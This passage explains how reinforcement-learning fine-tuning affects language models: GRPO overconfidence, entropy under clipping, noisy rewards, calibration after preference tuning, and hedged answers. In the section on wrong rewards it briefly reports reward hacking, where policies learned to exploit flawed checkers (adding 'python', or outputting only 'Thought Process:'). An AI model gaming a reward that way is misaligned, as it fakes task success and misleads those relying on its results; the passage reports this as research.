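Clipping is a separate safeguard that limits how much one batch of answers can change the policy, since these algorithms often take several update steps on the same batch. It uses the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, commonly with limits of 0.8 and 1.2. Training stops pushing a rewarded token's probability up once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and stops pushing a penalized token's probability down once its ratio falls below 0.8.

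### Why dividing by the standard deviation rewards overconfidence

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) trained models to predict events that depend partly on chance. The model stated the probability of an event, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome. As with the reward-model loss, stating the true probability earns the highest reward on average, so training should produce a calibrated model.

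In their first task, which was synthetic, they assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories, gave each category its own true rate of "yes" answers, and drew each answer at random at that rate. The model was only a table of adjustable probabilities over 99 possible replies, from 0.01 to 0.99. In the second task, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity in cells. The answers came from a real experiment, and the test used genes the model had not trained on.

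In the table, ECE measures the gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened, and AUROC measures how well the predictions separate events that happened from those that didn't.

| Algorithm | ECE, synthetic | ECE, genes | AUROC, synthetic | AUROC, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
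| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

On the synthetic task, standard GRPO predicted 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. This overconfidence was not visible in accuracy, measured as the share of predictions on the correct side of 50%, because all four methods scored 75% on the synthetic task and 67–68% on genes.

The gene result may overstate how overconfident a model trained with GRPO has to be. The researchers evaluated all four models late in training, even though GRPO's reward on validation data had begun to fall early. A developer who stopped sooner would probably have had a less overconfident model. Clipping didn't cause the overconfidence, since results on the synthetic task were nearly identical with no clipping, the usual limits and very tight limits.

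An example shows how the division causes this. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and half the predictions in a group are 70% and the other half are 99%. GRPO scores the whole group against the same outcome.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for saying 99%, minus reward for saying 70% | +0.35 | −3.40 | −0.78 |
| Advantage of saying 99%, without the division | +0.17 | −1.70 | −0.39 |
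| Advantage of saying 99%, with the division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

The logarithmic reward discourages overconfidence by penalizing confident misses heavily. Dividing by the standard deviation makes such a miss count no more than a slight win, so all that matters is which of the two predictions scores higher. The more extreme prediction does so in 70% of cases, so the reward now pushes the model toward the majority outcome instead of the probability it was designed to elicit.

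With a wider range of predictions, the expected advantage of predicting $\hat p$ for an event with true probability *p* is approximately

$$\frac{p}{\sigma_1}\big(\ln \hat p-\mu_1\big)+\frac{1-p}{\sigma_0}\big(\ln(1-\hat p)-\mu_0\big)$$

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, with subscript 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. While the policy's predictions are spread evenly over all values, the two standard deviations are equal and the division does little harm. Once predictions cluster above 50%, σ₀ exceeds σ₁, so the penalty for overconfidence carries less weight. Predictions then rise further, which widens the difference. Bereket and Leskovec calculated similar biases for a reward based on squared error.

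When there are more than two outcomes, the division can cause distortions other than overconfidence. *AlphaBet* (2026), which describes an agent trained to forecast events, proves that the division leaves the target unchanged only if the rewards have the same standard deviation under every outcome. Otherwise, it can sharpen the predicted distribution, flatten it or move probability from one outcome to another. The agent's developers therefore dropped the division. Their proof covers a single reporting update, so it does not guarantee that the finished agent is calibrated.

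Bereket and Leskovec mention preference modeling, or predicting which answer a labeler will choose, as another task with chance outcomes, but they did not test it. Their result suggests that an AI judge trained with standard GRPO on one label per pair would report 99% confidence when labelers split 70/30. Training the judge directly on vote shares would avoid this overconfidence, but it requires good estimates of the shares in advance. For a policy that suggests drinks instead of stating probabilities, removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards would not be enough to restore the 70/30 split, because the standard objective already favors suggesting the same drink almost every time when β is small.

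### How a reward with no information changes entropy

Training a model on random rewards can make its outputs less varied, even though the rewards don't depend on its answers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and rewarded each answer on a coin toss. Output entropy fell steadily with standard clipping but rose without clipping. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, also found that random rewards with standard clipping lowered entropy in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent this. Both teams measured entropy over tokens or exact texts, so some of the lost variety may have been in wording only.

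Without clipping, the effect of random rewards on entropy depends on how strongly the policy favors one answer at the start. Random rewards push the log-odds of an answer up as often as down, but equal steps in log-odds can change entropy by different amounts. If the policy starts evenly split between coffee and tea, a step of 1 in either direction lowers entropy from 1 bit to 0.84. If it starts at 90% coffee, a step toward tea raises entropy from 0.47 bits to 0.78, while a step toward coffee lowers it to 0.24. These two results average 0.51, slightly higher than the starting entropy.

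For two answers, Chen and colleagues derive the expected change in entropy from one small update. It has the opposite sign to

$$\Phi = 1+(1-2q)\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

where *q* is the probability of the first answer. Entropy tends to fall when *q* is between 0.176 and 0.824, and to rise outside that range. A policy that suggests coffee 70% of the time would therefore become more decisive, and one that suggests it 90% of the time would become less so. Language models are usually very sure of the next token, which fits the rise in entropy that the researchers saw without clipping.

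Clipping reverses the trend because its limits are much easier for rare tokens to reach. Suppose one token has a 95% probability and another has 1%:

- If random rewards favor the common token, its probability can rise to at most 100%. Its ratio then reaches only 1.05, so the upper limit never stops it.
- If they favor the rare token, its ratio reaches 1.2 as soon as its probability is 1.2%, and the upper limit blocks further gains.
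- If they penalize the rare token, the lower limit stops its fall at 0.8%. The common token would have to fall to 76% before the lower limit protected it.

The upper limit therefore lowers entropy by limiting increases in the probability of rare tokens, and the lower limit raises entropy by limiting decreases. Park and colleagues prove the direction of each effect for simplified updates, assuming that one token dominates. Before training, a small Qwen model gave one token a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions in its answers. Random rewards left entropy roughly constant when training started from a randomly initialized model, whose predictions were nearly uniform.

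When the limits are equally far from 1, the upper limit lowers entropy more than the lower limit raises it. The researchers made four copies of a partly trained model and gave each the same next update with different clipping. The upper limit's effect was two to three times as large as the lower limit's. This test used real rewards, so the bias isn't limited to coin-toss rewards. But correct rewards also lower entropy by suppressing wrong answers, and entropy still fell during training with real rewards after the researchers removed the upper limit. Removing it raised the share of competition-style problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 32 attempts from 53.5% to 58.5%, while the model's average success rate stayed at about 38%.

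Park and colleagues suggest that lower entropy may explain reports that random rewards can improve mathematical accuracy, but Chen and colleagues disagree. In their experiments, accuracy often improved without clipping, even as entropy rose, and could decline with clipping. Clipping also affected no more than 0.2% of tokens in their Qwen runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that clipping affects entropy but doesn't teach the model anything useful, and that models that already solve most of the training problems are more likely to gain from random rewards. Removing clipping is risky, though. One Llama-based model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps before its updates became so large that performance collapsed.

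In preference tuning, an uninformative comparison may therefore still change the policy. In the formula for the best policy, an exact tie preserves the reference policy's odds, but clipped training can still move probability toward whatever the model already favored. None of these experiments used preference labels, so they don't show how large the effect would be in preference tuning.

### The dispute over wrong rewards

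Studies published in 2026 reach very different conclusions about how many wrong rewards this kind of training can tolerate. One of the more optimistic accounts comes from Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*. They measure the quality of a checker by

$$J = 1-\text{false positive rate}-\text{false negative rate}$$

If both error rates equal the flip rate ε, then *J* is 1 − 2ε. Flipped labels shrink a vote's distance from an even split by the same factor. In a model of GRPO without a KL penalty, the policy eventually stops giving wrong answers whenever *J* is positive, and noise only slows this. If *J* is negative, the policy learns to give wrong answers.

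They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems. It solved 12.8% of new problems before training and 20.8% after training with correct rewards. With random errors, it reached 18.6% at a *J* of 0.7, about 15% at 0.3 and 13.4% at 0. At −0.1, it fell to 0.16%. These results fit the predicted turning point at zero, but the runs were too short to show whether training with noisy rewards eventually catches up with training with correct ones.

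The theory also predicts that when several answers are correct and earn the same reward, the one that was most likely at the start eventually takes all the probability. For example, if coffee and tea both counted as correct and coffee started slightly more likely, tea would eventually lose all its probability. Noise slows this loss of variety too, but doesn't prevent it as long as *J* is positive.

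El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with a KL penalty, noise does make the final policy worse, because the weakened reward has to compete with a penalty of unchanged strength. The last term of the equilibrium equation becomes

$$\frac{J}{\beta\sqrt{f(1-f)}}$$

where *f* is the share of answers that receive a reward. The loss can be negligible, however. At β = 0.1 and with a reference policy that is right half the time, 20% random flips lead to a policy that errs about once in three million answers. At 45% flips, it is right 88% of the time. The survey *Checking the Checkers* reports that random flips cost El Mansouri and colleagues' models between 0.2 and 30.7 points after a fixed amount of training. Losses near the top of that range probably owe more to slow or unstable learning than to the KL penalty, and restoring clipping, which the main experiments had left out, recovered about 6 points.

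Three other studies directly tested tolerance to noisy rewards. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained models on short programming problems. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) used mathematics and database queries. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles.

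| Study | What was wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | All rewards in a group flipped together, with a new draw each time | Within about 1 point of clean training at 20% flips and 2 points at 30%; much worse from 40% |
| Zhu and Kang | The answer key, which contained the model's own wrong answers | Accuracy 1.5% lower with 10% wrong answers and 9.8% lower with 100% |
| Rahman and colleagues | The answer key, which contained the model's most common wrong answer | Qwen kept its gains on mathematics and science at up to 70% wrong; Llama, and Qwen on graph puzzles, declined from 50% |

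Part of the disagreement is about data quality. Zhu and Kang re-examined a dataset behind an earlier claim that models learn well from entirely wrong answers, and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right. After they removed these, training did no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box. The studies also use different measures. Rahman and colleagues mainly ask whether a model still improves, while Zhu and Kang ask how far it falls short of training on clean data. A Qwen model can keep most of its gains and still score several points lower than it would with clean data.

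Reward errors do more harm when they persist. Plesner and colleagues flipped rewards at random each time a problem came up, so correct rewards outnumbered wrong ones over repeated visits. An error in an answer key is the same on every visit, so more training reinforces it. Zhu and Kang argue that this makes independent flips a poor model of the noise found in practice. They corrected 600 database problems, 62% of which contained human errors, and training on the corrected versions gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than training on the originals.

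Flipping a whole group is also an unusually mild form of noise. It reverses every advantage in the group, so at a flip rate of ε the average advantage is 1 − 2ε times the correct one. Flipping individual rewards can create a signal where there should be none. If all eight answers in a group are correct, every advantage should be 0, and flipping the whole group leaves them at 0. If a single reward flips, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. Without division by the standard deviation, these would be −0.88 and +0.13. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, a 10% rate of whole-group flips lowered Qwen3 8B's best score only from 0.900 to 0.891, while flipping individual rewards lowered it to 0.864. Each noisy setting had only two to six runs.

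A wrong label also does more harm if it matches an answer the model tends to give. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong label active if the model can produce a matching answer, and inactive otherwise. An inactive label gives every answer in the group zero reward, so all the advantages are 0, while an active label rewards the mistake. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels came from the model itself, and the model earned 149% more reward on them than on correct labels. Its entropy was 9% lower on average, because training reinforced errors it already tended to make. This is direct evidence that wrong labels can make a policy more decisive.

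*Checking the Checkers* similarly concludes from 58 studies that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors the policy can learn to trigger may stall or ruin it. In one experiment, a checker that wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another, an AI judge tended to approve answers that opened as if reasoning would follow, and 94% of the policy's outputs became just the words "Thought Process:".

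The survey mostly leaves out learned preference models, but a reward model that scores lists or jargon too highly has an error of this second kind, because a policy can easily add them to its responses.

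## Calibration before and after preference tuning

Ordinary preference votes and noisy rewards can both push a policy toward certainty. Whether its probabilities are then wrong depends on what they should match. They could match how often the model is correct, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. They could also match how people's preferences split, so that the model gives coffee a probability of 70% if 70% of people favor it. Researchers call both properties calibration, but most experiments measure only the first.

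### Matching the truth and matching people

Suppose 60% of labelers choose the right answer to a factual question with two possible answers. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 100% is perfectly calibrated for correctness, but its total variation distance from the labelers is 0.4. If a model instead copies the 60/40 split on such questions, it matches the labelers exactly but has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.4.

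Calibration for correctness is also an average over many questions, so a model can be well calibrated without matching the labelers' split on any one of them. Suppose labelers split 90/10 on half of the questions and 50/50 on the rest, while a model reports 70% for the favorite every time. Scored against the vote of a random labeler, the model is right 70% of the time and its ECE is zero, but its reported probability is off from the real split by 20 percentage points on every question.

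*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that standard measures don't distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question itself, for example because it has several valid answers. If a model is 70% sure of a capital city, more training data could bring it to 100%. On the drink question, the 70% reflects disagreement among the labelers, and more data would only confirm it.

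### Calibration on tests with known answers

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published an early comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training. It used part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and compared the probability the model gave each option from A to D with how often that option was right. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 afterward. The low starting value was expected in theory, because pre-training loss is lowest when predicted probabilities equal real frequencies. Post-training combined human preference labels with rewards from other models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the human labels.

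Developers now rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Newer comparisons therefore rely mostly on models whose weights anyone can download. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tests six of these on MMLU before and after tuning. It tests each tuned model both with plain text prompts and in the chat format, which marks user and assistant turns. Like OpenAI, it calculates ECE over all four answer options.

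| Model | ECE before tuning | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate but less well calibrated. The drop in calibration ranged from 0.05 for the larger Llama model to 0.36 for the smaller Gemma model, so it must depend heavily on the model and how its developer tuned it. These figures cover all of post-training, not just preference tuning.

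Slocum and colleagues isolated the effect of preference tuning by starting with a version of Mistral-7B that had learned only to imitate conversations. Training it with DPO on the UltraFeedback preference data (β = 0.1) made its calibration clearly worse on both MMLU and TruthfulQA. They also trained versions with Soft Preference Learning, which gives entropy a larger weight in the objective. As that weight increased, calibration error fell below DPO's and soon below the starting model's, while accuracy stayed about the same, or rose slightly when the increase was small.

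Multiple-choice tests are an easy case for this method. When the whole answer is a single letter, the method's global temperature has the same effect as the ordinary sampling temperature, so a developer could get much of the improvement by adjusting the sampling temperature after training. The experiment also measured only correctness, not how closely the model matched the split among labelers.

### Retraining a tuned model on correct answers

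A tuned model can regain much of its calibration with a little more training. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied three models tuned with DPO and Vicuna-7B, which they describe as tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They used a method called calibration-aware fine-tuning, training each model to predict the correct letter on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. They tested the models on 2,000 other questions from the same sources and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in training.

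The method was compared with temperature scaling, which softens a finished model's probabilities by an amount fitted on questions with known answers. The ECE figures below are calculated only from the option the model favored, which tends to give higher values than averaging over all four options.

| Model | Familiar questions: tuned | Temperature scaling | Retrained | ARC-Challenge: tuned | Temperature scaling | Retrained |
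|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

The version in the table has no separate penalty for miscalibration. The researchers tried adding one, but it made little difference, presumably because the usual loss for predicting the correct letter already favors accurate probabilities. Accuracy on familiar questions rose by 1 to 4 points. When GPT-4 compared written answers from before and after retraining, it chose the retrained model's answers 46% to 62% of the time, so retraining doesn't seem to have undone the benefits of preference tuning.

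When calibration error is measured over all four options, temperature scaling beat retraining on familiar questions for every model, for example by 0.034 to 0.058 for Llama. Retraining did better on ARC-Challenge for three of the four models. The choice between them therefore depends on whether a developer needs reliable probabilities for every option or only for the model's top choice, and on how much the questions will differ from the familiar ones.

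Another version of the method also trained the models to predict the text of the questions. Accuracy rose by 17 to 23 points on the familiar tests but by only 2 to 8 points on ARC-Challenge, and ECE on the familiar tests was between 0.05 and 0.10. Xiao, Hou and colleagues attribute the higher calibration error to an accuracy threshold, which they define as the highest accuracy that any perfectly calibrated model can reach. Perfect calibration above the threshold is therefore impossible by definition, and they don't establish where the threshold lies for a given kind of network.

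### Why tuning makes models overconfident

Xiao, Hou and colleagues attribute overconfidence after preference tuning to preference collapse, in which the exponent 1/β inflates the majority's share. They argue that the same happens on multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct.

The weak point in this explanation is the step from preference labels to MMLU. The exponent amplifies annotators' votes, but annotators didn't vote on MMLU's answer letters. The retraining experiment doesn't settle whether the explanation is right, because learning from correct answers should improve calibration whatever had damaged it.

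Labelers' taste for typical text offers a more direct route, since rewarding likely answers raises the model's original probabilities to a power above 1. Suppose a calibrated model answers two-option questions with confidence levels of 60%, 70% and 90%, and tuning raises its odds to the third power:

| Original confidence and accuracy | Confidence after sharpening | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 17 points |
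| 70% | 93% | 23 points |
| 90% | 99.9% | 10 points |

With equal numbers of questions at each level, ECE rises from 0 to 0.17, even though the model's most likely answers stay the same. This error is within the range that Xiao, Hou and colleagues measured in tuned models, but that doesn't show that typicality bias caused the errors they measured.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, offer a broader explanation. Initial training and supervised tuning maximize the likelihood of the training data, whereas reinforcement learning maximizes reward. Suppose that for a group of questions that look alike to the model, A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. If the model answers A with probability *q* and earns 1 point for each correct answer, its expected reward is

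$$0.7q+0.3(1-q)=0.3+0.4q$$

Suppose the label is A for 70% of questions and B for the rest, and a policy answers A with probability *q*, earning a reward of 1 when it matches the label and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is highest at *q* = 1, so the best policy always answers A. Supervised training on the same questions has its lowest loss at *q* = 0.7. A KL penalty with weight β weakens the effect of the reward but doesn't remove it. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy evenly split between A and B, the best policy answers A 98% of the time.

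Xie and colleagues extend the argument to DPO, which fits the probability that one answer is preferred to another rather than the probability the model gives each answer.

These two explanations overlap, because preference tuning is itself a form of training for reward. Such training can make a model nearly certain where labelers were divided. It can also make a model nearly certain where it lacks knowledge, even when every label is correct.

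Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense propose a third influence, which they call ownership bias. They asked models whether a proposed answer to a question was correct, presenting the answer either in the user's message or as the model's own earlier response. When the answer appeared as the model's own, the probability the model gave to "true" was higher by an average of 16 percentage points across the six open models and by 8 points for GPT-5.2. The increases were generally larger when models had to state their confidence in words.

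The researchers asked the models how confident they were in each of the four options, including options the model would not have chosen, and presented each one as either the user's answer or the model's own. Only one option can be right, so the four confidence scores should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked for confidence, the average total was 135–243% for answers presented as the user's and 198–315% for answers presented as the model's own. Presenting an answer as the user's therefore reduced overconfidence but did not eliminate it.

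Ownership bias can't explain most of the loss of calibration on ordinary multiple-choice questions, because researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters before the model has given an answer it could favor as its own. Tuning raised the six models' average ECE from 0.06 to 0.19 even with plain text prompts, and the chat format added only another 0.03.

### Overconfidence without preference labels

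If conflicting preference labels were the main cause of overconfidence, training on answers that a program can check should avoid it. Several studies published in 2026 make it possible to test this. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data from seven benchmarks with known answers. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compared supervised training with GRPO on common-sense questions and on content moderation, where a model classifies prompts as safe or unsafe.

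| Test | ECE at the start | Supervised | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues: average of seven tasks, Qwen3-4B | 0.163 | 0.034 | 0.135 | 0.117 |
| Yaldiz and colleagues: common sense, Qwen3-8B | 0.168 | 0.060 | 0.148 | – |
| Yaldiz and colleagues: content moderation, Qwen3-8B | 0.173 | 0.039 | 0.107 | – |

GRPO and DPO lowered the expected calibration error (ECE), but both teams attribute GRPO's improvement mainly to higher accuracy. For example, a model that is always 99% confident has an ECE of 0.19 at 80% accuracy and 0.14 at 85%. Xie and colleagues also used AUROC to measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Supervised training raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, while GRPO left it nearly unchanged at 0.809 and DPO lowered it to 0.785.

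This difference matters when a system uses confidence to decide its next step. Xie and colleagues built a system that answered trivia questions and looked up documents whenever the model's confidence in its answer fell below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%, because few confidence scores lay between those values. After supervised training, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. With a threshold of 0.7, the system then achieved 95% of the possible gain in accuracy while running searches for 58% of the questions.

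In another experiment, training on checkable answers made overconfidence worse. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured by a version of ECE that counts only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

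Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that, without a term that rewards entropy, every policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on a single answer. Their argument shows only that collapsing onto one correct answer is optimal, not that it is necessary, because a policy that divides its probability among several correct answers also earns the full reward. Certainty is well calibrated in a policy that is always right, so near-certainty is a problem only when it extends to questions that the model gets wrong.

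Yaldiz and colleagues examined how this happens in models that write out their reasoning before answering. They sampled 64 responses to each question from the models before GRPO training. The final answer had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to 99.9% of responses, depending on the model and dataset. GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model produces, and almost none of these expressed moderate confidence.

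To test their suspicion that the final answer merely repeats the conclusion of the reasoning, the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in 92% to 100% of cases, and its confidence usually stayed close to 1. The probability of the final letter therefore mainly measures how clearly the reasoning points to that letter. Doubt about whether the reasoning is sound has to be measured another way, for example by checking whether repeated samples reach different conclusions.

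This finding complicates the comparison with supervised training, because the supervised models learned to answer directly, while the models trained with GRPO reasoned first. Some of the difference in calibration may therefore come from the reasoning rather than the training objective. Xie and colleagues also found much better calibration after supervised training that included the model's own reasoning on mathematics problems, which suggests that the objective matters too. But they tested their model on the same seven kinds of task they trained it on.

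Yaldiz and colleagues improved calibration with a small change to GRPO. They replaced its update for the final answer with a loss that favored certainty when the answer was right and equal probabilities for all options when it was wrong. This cut the larger model's ECE from 0.148 to 0.106 on common-sense questions and from 0.107 to 0.071 on content moderation. Accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points.

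These experiments show that a model can be badly overconfident after training on checkable answers, so clean preference labels wouldn't guarantee good calibration. The experiments don't show that conflicting labels are harmless in preference tuning, since overconfidence can have several causes. The starting models had also already been tuned, and according to Xie and colleagues, the last stage for the Qwen3 models was reinforcement learning. Most of the results therefore show that GRPO failed to remove existing overconfidence, and only the mathematics experiment shows it increasing. GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which made models overconfident about chance outcomes, may also have contributed.

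### What temperature scaling can repair

Temperature scaling replaces each option's probability $p_i$ with

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature. A value above 1 moves the probabilities closer together without changing their order. If tuning has raised a model's odds to the third power, as in the earlier example, a temperature of 3 reverses the change exactly and turns 77%, 93% and 99.9% back into 60%, 70% and 90%. This is why a single number can repair so much of the damage on multiple-choice tests. It works to the extent that tuning has sharpened every question by a similar amount.

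Developers normally need questions with known answers to choose the temperature. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a method that instead uses the confidence of a model that has only been pre-trained as a guide. With Gemma 3 12B as the guide, DeepSeek-V3 had an ECE of 0.067 on medical exam questions after correction, compared with 0.044 for the guide itself.

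A temperature that suits one set of questions may not suit another. The temperature that Xiao, Hou and colleagues fitted for Olmo 2 cut ECE from 0.156 to 0.067 on familiar questions but only from 0.133 to 0.116 on ARC-Challenge.

Temperature scaling also can't restore information that the probabilities no longer contain. Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions, each with 99.9% confidence, and gets 75 right. A temperature of 6.3 lowers every confidence to 75%, which brings ECE to zero, but a user still can't tell which 25 answers are wrong. Models whose final answer letter only repeats the conclusion of their reasoning come close to this situation.

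Calibration is harder to measure for longer answers. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) notes that the usual multiple-choice versions of ECE don't apply to free-form text, because it has no fixed list of options, and uses a measure based on meaning instead. A temperature that corrects the probability of a single answer letter can also add errors throughout a long answer.

A temperature chosen to make confidence match correctness also does not recover how labelers split. At β = 0.1, undoing the exponent takes a temperature of 10. If factual questions called for a temperature of 3, a policy trained on the 70/30 drink vote from an evenly split reference would still suggest coffee 94% of the time. Similarly, rescaling the confidence of the classifier that Baan and colleagues tested brought it only slightly closer to the human vote shares.

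### Predicting how people will disagree

Whether tuned models seem able to predict disagreement depends on how researchers ask for the prediction. On the surveys Meister and colleagues used, GPT-4 was far more accurate when it described a group's opinions in writing than when its output probabilities were used as the estimate. Researchers who measure only those probabilities could therefore wrongly conclude that a model can't predict disagreement.

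In the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets, standard reward models couldn't identify which pairs of answers labelers disagreed on, while models that predicted a distribution of scores had modest success. Disagreement is therefore somewhat predictable from the text of the answers, but training on ordinary comparisons doesn't seem to teach a model to recognize it.

Supervised training can teach a model to predict how annotators split if the labels record their disagreement. If annotators vote 70/30, a model trained on every label should learn to give the majority answer a probability of 70%, while one trained only on the majority label should learn to give it 100%. Both would be calibrated to their own training labels, but only the first model's probabilities would match the annotators' votes.

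The results from Yaldiz and colleagues suggest a difficulty for models that reason before answering. If a model weighs coffee against tea and then settles on coffee, the final word may get a probability of 99% however evenly people are divided. Sampling many chains of reasoning and counting their conclusions might reveal more, but those counts would measure how often the model's conclusion varies between samples, which needn't match how often people disagree. Asking the model to estimate how people would vote would at least address that disagreement directly.

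Yaldiz and colleagues didn't test this, because they scored every answer against a single correct label. In their content moderation task, people can reasonably disagree about whether a prompt is unsafe, so a 60% confidence could mean that the model is unsure of the official label or that four people in ten would disagree with that label. Telling these apart would require several people's judgements of each prompt and a score that compares the model's probability with the split in those judgements.

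## When disagreement produces hedged wording

A model can acknowledge disagreement by writing that tastes differ or by setting out both sides. As with any other answer, preference tuning makes such a hedged answer more likely only if labelers choose it over the alternatives. Disagreement between labelers who prefer coffee and labelers who prefer tea therefore leads to hedged wording only if they choose hedged answers over ones that pick a drink.

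### Two groups and a two-sided answer

Suppose labelers form two equal groups. One group values answer A at 4 and answer B at 0, and the other values B at 4 and A at 0. A two-sided answer, H, is worth *h* to everyone. If each labeler follows the Bradley–Terry model with their own group's values, the share of labelers who prefer H to A is the average over the two groups:

$$P(H \succ A)=\tfrac12\,\sigma(h-4)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(h)$$

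The same share prefers H to B. Both shares exceed one half only if *h* is above 2, the average value of each side's answer. A and B split the vote evenly, so a reward model gives them equal rewards and places H above or below them. The table shows the best policy for that reward at β = 0.1, with a reference policy that gives all three answers equally often.

| Value of the hedge (*h*) | H beats either side | Policy gives H | Policy gives each side | Entropy |
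|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 0.5% | 49.7% | 1.04 bits |
| 1.5 | 45% | 6% | 47% | 1.25 bits |
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 33% | 1.58 bits |
| 2.5 | 55% | 81% | 10% | 0.89 bits |
| 3 | 61% | 98% | 1% | 0.17 bits |

The two groups disagree equally strongly in every row. Users get the same careful answer almost every time at *h* = 3, while at *h* = 1 they get a firm answer for one side, and which side depends on chance.

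Disagreement still helps produce the hedge. If everyone valued A at 4, a hedge valued at 3 would lose to A in 73% of comparisons, and the policy would give the hedge about once for every 22,000 times it gave A. When labelers are split, each side's answer has a lower average value, so an answer that everyone finds acceptable can win. Tea won the Borda count for a similar reason in the earlier example with water.

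At *h* = 1, the policy chooses evenly between the two groups' answers only if the groups are almost exactly equal in size. If they make up 52% and 48% of labelers, and labelers compare all three pairs equally often, the policy gives the larger group's answer about 71% of the time. Unequal groups also make the policy hedge less. With a 70/30 split and *h* = 3, it gives H and the majority's answer about half the time each, and almost never gives the minority's answer.

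### How people rate doubtful answers

Nobody observes *h* directly, but several studies have measured whether people favor confident wording. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some cases and "cautious, defensive and uncertain" in others. Separate groups of people rated the texts for quality, for assertiveness and for specific errors.

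Assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, and the cautious texts got the lowest quality ratings. The researchers note that the causal direction is unclear, since people may perceive good answers as more assertive. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and in a related experiment refusals lowered quality scores more than any other fault. These tasks are also a poor guide to contested questions, because there is little reason to sound unsure in a product description.

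Hosking and colleagues themselves checked a sample of the texts and found that the hired raters missed more factual errors when a text was assertive. The raters also reported more errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Some of the preference for assertive answers may therefore be a mistake that labelers share.

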